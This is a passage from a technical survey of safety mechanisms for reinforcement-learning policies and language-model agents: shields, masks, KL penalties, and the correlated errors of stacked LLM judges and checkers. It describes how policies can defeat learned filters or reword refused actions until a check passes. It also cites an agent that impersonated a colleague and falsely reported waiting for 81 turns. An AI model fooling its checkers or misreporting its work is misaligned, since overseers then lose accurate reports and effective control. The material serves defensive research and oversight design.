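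Krasowski and colleagues argue that their results probably carry over to complicated systems, because engineers often reduce such systems to simple models with an allowance for error. That is a good reason to expect the safety guarantee to carry over, but a weaker reason to expect the same of the ranking by reward, which also depends on the task and how the policy explores.

The benefit of the penalty also depends on a checker that the policy can't fool. In these tasks, the policy could avoid the penalty only by proposing safe actions. With a learned checker, a policy can also avoid it by finding unsafe actions that the checker misses. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2018) in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter. Penalizing each override increases the incentive to do this.

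### Shielding the probabilities before the choice

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) applies the constraint to the policy's probabilities before the system draws an action. The method needs no model of the environment. It gives the learner a running budget for expected future cost, where cost measures harm. A second network, the cost critic, learns to estimate the lowest future cost achievable after each action. If the expected cost under the policy's probabilities would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost.

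Leaving out discounting, let *t* be the expected cost of the policy's own choice, *b* the cost of the backup action and *x* the budget. The backup action gets the weight

$$\lambda = \frac{t - x}{t - b}$$

which brings the expected cost down to exactly *x*. This is soft blending with a weight that depends on a check.

Suppose that in the running example C costs 1, the other actions cost nothing and the budget is 0.05. The capable policy's expected cost is 0.5, so the backup action A gets a weight of 0.9. The mixture plays A with probability 0.905, B with 0.045 and C with 0.05, for an average reward of only 0.543.

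Training improves on this because the learner's updates take the shield into account. The policy learns to propose B 95 per cent of the time and C 5 per cent, which keeps it within the budget, requires no backup action and earns 0.905. The reward favours C, so the policy learns to use the whole budget on it. A designer should therefore set the budget at a level of harm that would be acceptable all the time.

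The guarantee covers only the expected cost, and it depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic's largest error is Δ, the expected cost can exceed the budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 could allow an excess of 2. The limits in the experiments were 5 and 10, so the guarantee would be noticeably weaker but still useful. It is weakest early in training, when the critic is least accurate. The proof that the shield permits a near-optimal policy covers only deterministic environments.

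Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each. ProSh stayed below the cost limit throughout training on the two running and hopping tasks, and after a short initial period on the two tasks that involved driving in circles. On the two tasks that involved reaching a goal among hazards, it was safer than most alternatives but did not reliably stay within the limit. The only method that reliably stayed within the limit on those two tasks earned almost no reward.

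### Giving rejected actions no value

RECREG, whose separately trained backup policy takes over when a proposal is too risky, changes the learning rule instead. Goodall and Belardinelli were concerned that if an inaccurate checker lets a harmful but well-rewarded action through early in training, the learner may keep proposing it long after the checker has improved. An earlier method, Recovery RL, records the proposed action as if the system had carried it out, but they argue that this doesn't solve the problem.

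After a rejection, RECREG moves the rejected action's value towards zero and updates the executed action's value with the reward that followed. In the running example, C's value falls to zero whether the trusted policy's action or B replaces it, so the learner settles on B.

Goodall and Belardinelli prove that these updates converge to the best policy among those that use only permitted actions. The proof requires non-negative rewards, so that zero is the lowest possible value. If every action had a negative reward, such as a penalty for fuel use, a rejected action worth zero would look better than any permitted one. An engineer would then have to shift the rewards or use a lower value for rejected actions. If the checker wrongly rejects B, the learner will still value B at zero.

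The shield that allows the best policy in theory may be harder to learn with. Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with ProbShield, which can use a risk budget more flexibly but requires the policy to also divide its remaining risk among the possible next states. Both methods used the environment's exact transition probabilities. RECREG got higher reward on all four tasks, including 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid world with bombs. Both met the safety limits, apart from small shortfalls within the measurement error.

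### Removing the shield after training

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), by Alshiekh and colleagues, states that the shield has to stay active after learning. A policy that was never exposed to the consequences of an unsafe action during training may not have learned to avoid it. If the robot learned to propose full speed and let the filter brake, it would drive into the wall at that speed once the filter was removed.

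Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that the training process adapts when actions start to have different effects, but a frozen policy doesn't. Once training has ended, the capable policy therefore keeps making the choices that suited the environment in which it trained.

Masking can leave a similar problem that is hidden while the mask is on. Suppose the capable policy in the running example trains with C masked until it plays B 99.9 per cent of the time. If each action has its own adjustable logit, standard policy-gradient training changes the logits of A and B but not C, so the policy will play C about 10 per cent of the time once the mask is removed. In a neural network, the actions share most of their weights, so C could become more or less likely than this.

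In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), researchers tested this directly by training an agent behind a shield for 1,000 episodes, then removing the shield either all at once or gradually, by applying it with a probability that fell from 1 to 0. The agent still earned more than one trained without a shield, because the shield had helped it find a rare reward early on. With gradual removal, it performed almost as well as it had with the shield. It still broke the safety rule at times, though considerably less often than the agent trained without a shield.

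The agent in that test kept learning as the shield was gradually removed, so it could adjust to the consequences of its mistakes. This makes gradual removal reasonable in a simulator, where mistakes do no damage. The test provides little evidence about a frozen policy, or about a system where the first violation is a disaster.

Before removing a checker, engineers can measure what share of the policy's proposals it still rejects. The checker rejected 86 per cent of proposals from the continuous PPO policy that learned from executed actions, so removing it would be reckless. For PPO with discrete actions and a penalty, the rate was close to zero, but that figure covers only the states the policy reached while the checker was protecting it. A gust stronger than any in training could put the quadrotor in a state where the policy had never had to choose an action.

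## How a flaw in the trusted policy or the checker spreads

Leaving a checker on protects the system only if the checker is right, and most other mechanisms need the trusted policy to be right. The same error can do very different amounts of damage under different mechanisms. The running example can test three errors:

- The trusted policy plays the harmful action C once in 1,000 times instead of once in 10,000, and plays A correspondingly less.
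- The trusted policy never plays the good action B, and plays A instead.
- The checker passes C every time.

The table gives the probability of C in each case. The last column gives the probability of B when the trusted policy never plays it.

| Mechanism | C, no error | C, trusted policy plays it ten times as often | C, trusted policy never plays B | C, checker misses it | B, trusted policy never plays it |
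|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.076 | 0.69 | 0.008 | 0 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Equal average | 0.2500 | 0.2505 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.225 |
| Equal product | 0.017 | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0 |
| Ratio cap of 10 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Mask from a separate list | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
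| Mask from the trusted policy | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Replacement | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Engineers wrote the separate list without using the trusted policy. The other mask bars any action that the trusted policy gives a probability below 0.0005.

### When the trusted policy does harm more often

The ratio cap, replacement and the KL penalty at β = 0.1 all pass on the tenfold error almost in full. With the KL penalty at β = 0.02, C becomes only about four times as likely, because its probability can't exceed 1. The odds of C still rise tenfold, from about 1:6 to 5:3.

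Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule for KL-penalised training. They study models that agree with a user's false belief, but the algebra applies to any bad behaviour. Training multiplies the odds of a bad response by the average of exp(reward / β) over the original model's bad responses, divided by the same average over its good ones. In the running example at β = 0.1, this ratio is about 26 however rare C is, so any error in the trusted policy's odds of C changes the trained policy's odds in proportion.

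The ratio can also change direction as training gets stronger. Suppose every good response scores 0.5, while 99 per cent of bad ones score 0.2 and the rest score 1. With β = 1, training cuts the odds of a bad response by a quarter. With the stronger setting of β = 0.1, it raises them by half, because the few high-scoring bad responses dominate the average. An engineer who tried β = 1 first would think training was removing the problem.

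With equal weights, the product takes the square root of the trusted probability, so a tenfold error in that probability becomes roughly threefold. Averaging the probabilities barely changes the result, but only because C already gets through a quarter of the time. More of the error carries through when control signals are averaged. If the trusted controller has 80 per cent of the weight and its steering command is off by 0.1, the final command is off by 0.08.

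The mask built from the trusted policy fails worst, because a small change in probability can determine whether an action is allowed. Once the trusted policy plays C five times in 10,000, the capable policy can play it with any probability. A threshold of 0.05 would tolerate a 500-fold error, but it would also block every good action that the trusted policy takes less than 5% of the time.

### When the trusted policy lacks a good action

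KL penalties, products and ratio caps all keep an action at zero probability if the trusted policy gives it zero, so they lose B. At β = 0.05, the setting that came closest to what a designer would want, the probability of C also rises from 0.008 to 0.69. With B gone, C is the only action that scores higher than A, so training shifts probability to C alone. A gap in the trusted policy's abilities can therefore cause harm, even though the trusted policy itself is no more dangerous than before.

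A KL budget copes better. The budget equivalent to β = 0.05, 2.39 nats, holds C to about 0.33 when B is missing.

Language models rarely give an action exactly zero probability, since the softmax gives every token some probability, but this helps only a little. If the trusted policy played B once in a million times, B would become 54 times as likely under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, which is still only about once in 18,000.

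Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, looked for this effect in models trained on tasks with checkable answers. They gave each trained model and its starting model up to thousands of attempts per question and recorded which questions each solved at least once. In six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, questions that only the trained model solved made up at most 2 per cent of all the questions it solved. One trained model solved 48 questions that its starting model could not, but failed on 175 that its starting model had solved. Training mostly made models more reliable on questions they could already solve. On one set of graph-colouring problems, a trained model got 96 per cent right at the first attempt, against 12 per cent for its starting model, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts.

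Reinforcement learning can reinforce a correct answer only after the model has produced one, so the KL penalty isn't the only cause. When Wu and colleagues instead trained a model directly on worked solutions, its coverage grew or held steady on all six benchmarks. A designer who knows what the trusted policy lacks may therefore do better to teach it that before using it to constrain the capable policy.

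Replacement and the mask from a separate list keep B because they let the capable policy supply it. Under either method, the damage grows in proportion to how often the checker misses C. The miss rate doesn't affect the soft methods because they have no checker.

### Small probabilities over a thousand steps

An agent may face a choice like this many times in one task. If each step has an independent probability *p* of harm, the chance of at least one harmful step in *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Over 1,000 steps, the running example gives:

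| Mechanism, applied at each step | No error | Trusted policy plays C ten times as often |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy alone | 9.5% | 63% |
| Replacement | 4.9% | 39% |
| Ratio cap of 10 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Mask from a separate list | 0% | 0% |

Even the trusted policy is not very safe over this many steps. The zero probability that the mask assigns to C is just as fragile, since keeping the total risk below 1 per cent would require a checker that misses C at most about once in 50,000 times.

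Real steps are seldom independent. Suppose C has a probability of 0.0005 at every step of every run. About 39 per cent of runs then contain at least one C. Now suppose a fault raises the probability to 0.05 in one run in a hundred, and the other runs are perfectly safe. The average probability per step and the expected number of harmful actions are the same as before, but only 1 per cent of runs contain any harmful actions. The second case is far better if a single harmful action is a disaster, but the two are equally bad if the damage adds up.

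Researchers have had the same difficulty interpreting how often AI agents fail at long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human fitted the data well. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would then succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. In 2026 he concluded that the chance of failure probably falls as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates for tasks of different lengths can't establish this. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same success rates, because the tasks that go wrong early are mostly the hard ones.

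Repeating the same task gives more information about whether the fault depends on the task or on the particular run. In the example with one faulty condition, if the fault depends on the task, two attempts would nearly always both contain C or both be clean. With a uniform risk, they would often differ.

Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that the short and long versions shared. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. Short tests may therefore underestimate the error rate per step in long runs, even before errors accumulate.

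Errors also persist. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a file was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A checker that looked at each of those turns separately would have found nothing wrong.

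The researchers had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. The median error entered 18 per cent of the way through. In 72 per cent of runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. Because every run failed, the figures don't show how often agents recover, but they suggest that a late handover can be of little use. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs, but in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

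### Two checks that fail together

The usual response to an unreliable check is to add another. If an action must pass two checks that each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions, together they miss 1 per cent when their errors are independent, but still 10 per cent when they miss the same actions.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai then compare seven alignment techniques against seven ways they might fail, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of their weaknesses.

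For cases in between, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula. If two checks have miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the joint miss rate is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two checks with miss rates of 10 per cent and a correlation of 0.3 jointly miss 3.7 per cent, nearly four times the 1 per cent expected if they were independent. With miss rates of 1 per cent and the same correlation, they jointly miss 0.31 per cent, about 31 times the 0.01 per cent expected. For a given correlation, multiplying the miss rates therefore underestimates the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the checks are more accurate.

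Two checks can make correlated errors even if they share no code or data. Suppose a fifth of harmful actions are hard to recognise, and each check misses 46 per cent of those but only 1 per cent of the rest, so each misses 10 per cent overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both checks miss the same 4.2 per cent of harmful actions, almost all of them hard to recognise.

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately so that a vote can override any one team's mistake. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 24 versions had faults, and those versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found a similar pattern in programs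 written by twelve language models for 224 problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43 per cent of the reliability gain that independent failures would have given, and less than 30 per cent when one model wrote all three.

### How often language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

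These percentages describe which wrong answer the models chose, not how often they were wrong together. A check that only permits or refuses can miss a harmful action in just one way, by permitting it, so the relevant measure is how often the models miss the same harmful action.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51 per cent to 41. A checker closely related to the capable policy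 may therefore pass errors that it should catch.

Newer judges are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap heavily. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

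Adding more judges soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families carried about as much independent information as two. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Majority votes can also do worse than one good model. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3 per cent accuracy for a vote of fifteen models and 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

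A safety system can refuse an action whenever any one of its checks objects, instead of taking a majority vote. This catches problems that only one check notices, but it also refuses a good action whenever any check wrongly flags it. Two checks that each wrongly flag 10 per cent of good actions will together flag 19 per cent if their errors are independent, and only 10 per cent if they coincide. Designers want independent errors because the checks are then less likely to all miss the same bad action, but that independence also increases false alarms.

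The average correlation between pairs of checks also doesn't determine how often a larger group fails together. Suppose three checks each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions and every pair jointly misses 2 per cent. All three might miss the same 2 per cent, or there might be no action that all three miss. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models it tested failed on the same 5.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2 per cent. The 5.2 per cent is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A designer should measure the joint miss rate of the whole stack directly.

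### Finding checks that fail differently

The evidence for the obvious remedy, choosing models from different companies, is weak. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' internal activations. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another method it rose from 8.4 to 8.9. The models erred so often that about half of their shared errors would have occurred even if their errors were independent. The same drop in correlation should matter more for checks that rarely miss.

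Reading the models' activations instead of their answers reduced shared errors from 13.3 to 9.1 per cent of false claims because the readings were more accurate. Errors in the readings were no more independent than errors in the answers.

Pairing models of different ability may do more to avoid shared errors than pairing models from different makers. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of much smaller open ones, which is encouraging for schemes that use a weak trusted model to check a strong one. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and a checker's errors can be nearly uncorrelated with the strong model's simply because the checker makes so many.

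*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports the most relevant test, which compared four language-model judges of agents' actions with a set of 174 rules that search the text of a proposed action for dangerous patterns. Of the 1,119 labelled actions in the test, 560 should have been blocked.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
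|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

A check's performance alone is a poor guide to how much it adds to other checks. Replacing one judge in the pair with the rules cut the pair's misses by three quarters, even though the rules were less accurate than that judge. Yang also extended the rules to cover cloud services, which cut the rules' own misses by a fifth. This made the stacks of three judges no safer, because they had already blocked every action the new rules caught.

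The 1.3 per cent figure is hard to rely on because it rests on seven missed actions and Yang's formal tests could not establish independence. The rules also missed 53 per cent of a set of actions from areas they weren't written for. Using a different mechanism doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors.

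The miss rate can also depend on what counts as a miss. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4 per cent of harmful actions if sending an action to a human counted as catching it, and 9.8 per cent if it didn't. The lower figure is right only if a human reviews those actions and stops them.

No one in that study adapted the actions to get past the checks, either. Suppose a capable policy can reword a refused action and try again. If each rewording had an independent 5.2 per cent chance of passing, at least one of twenty attempts would pass about two times in three. At 1.3 per cent, the chance would be 23 per cent. A system that stops after the first refusal avoids most of this risk.

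### One source behind several safeguards

Different mechanisms can share a weakness too, because designers often build several of them from the same trusted policy. Suppose engineers train the capable policy in the running example with a KL penalty at β = 0.1, then add the mask that bars whatever the trusted policy does less than five times in 10,000. If the trusted policy never plays C, C has a probability of zero. But if a flaw makes the trusted policy play C once in 1,000 times, both safeguards fail, because training raises C's probability to 0.025 and the mask doesn't bar it.

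A less accurate but separately built checker would do better. Suppose it misses one C in ten and hands the rest to the trusted policy. The probability of C is then 0.00026 without the error, which is worse than zero, and 0.0025 with it, a tenth of what the two matching safeguards allow.
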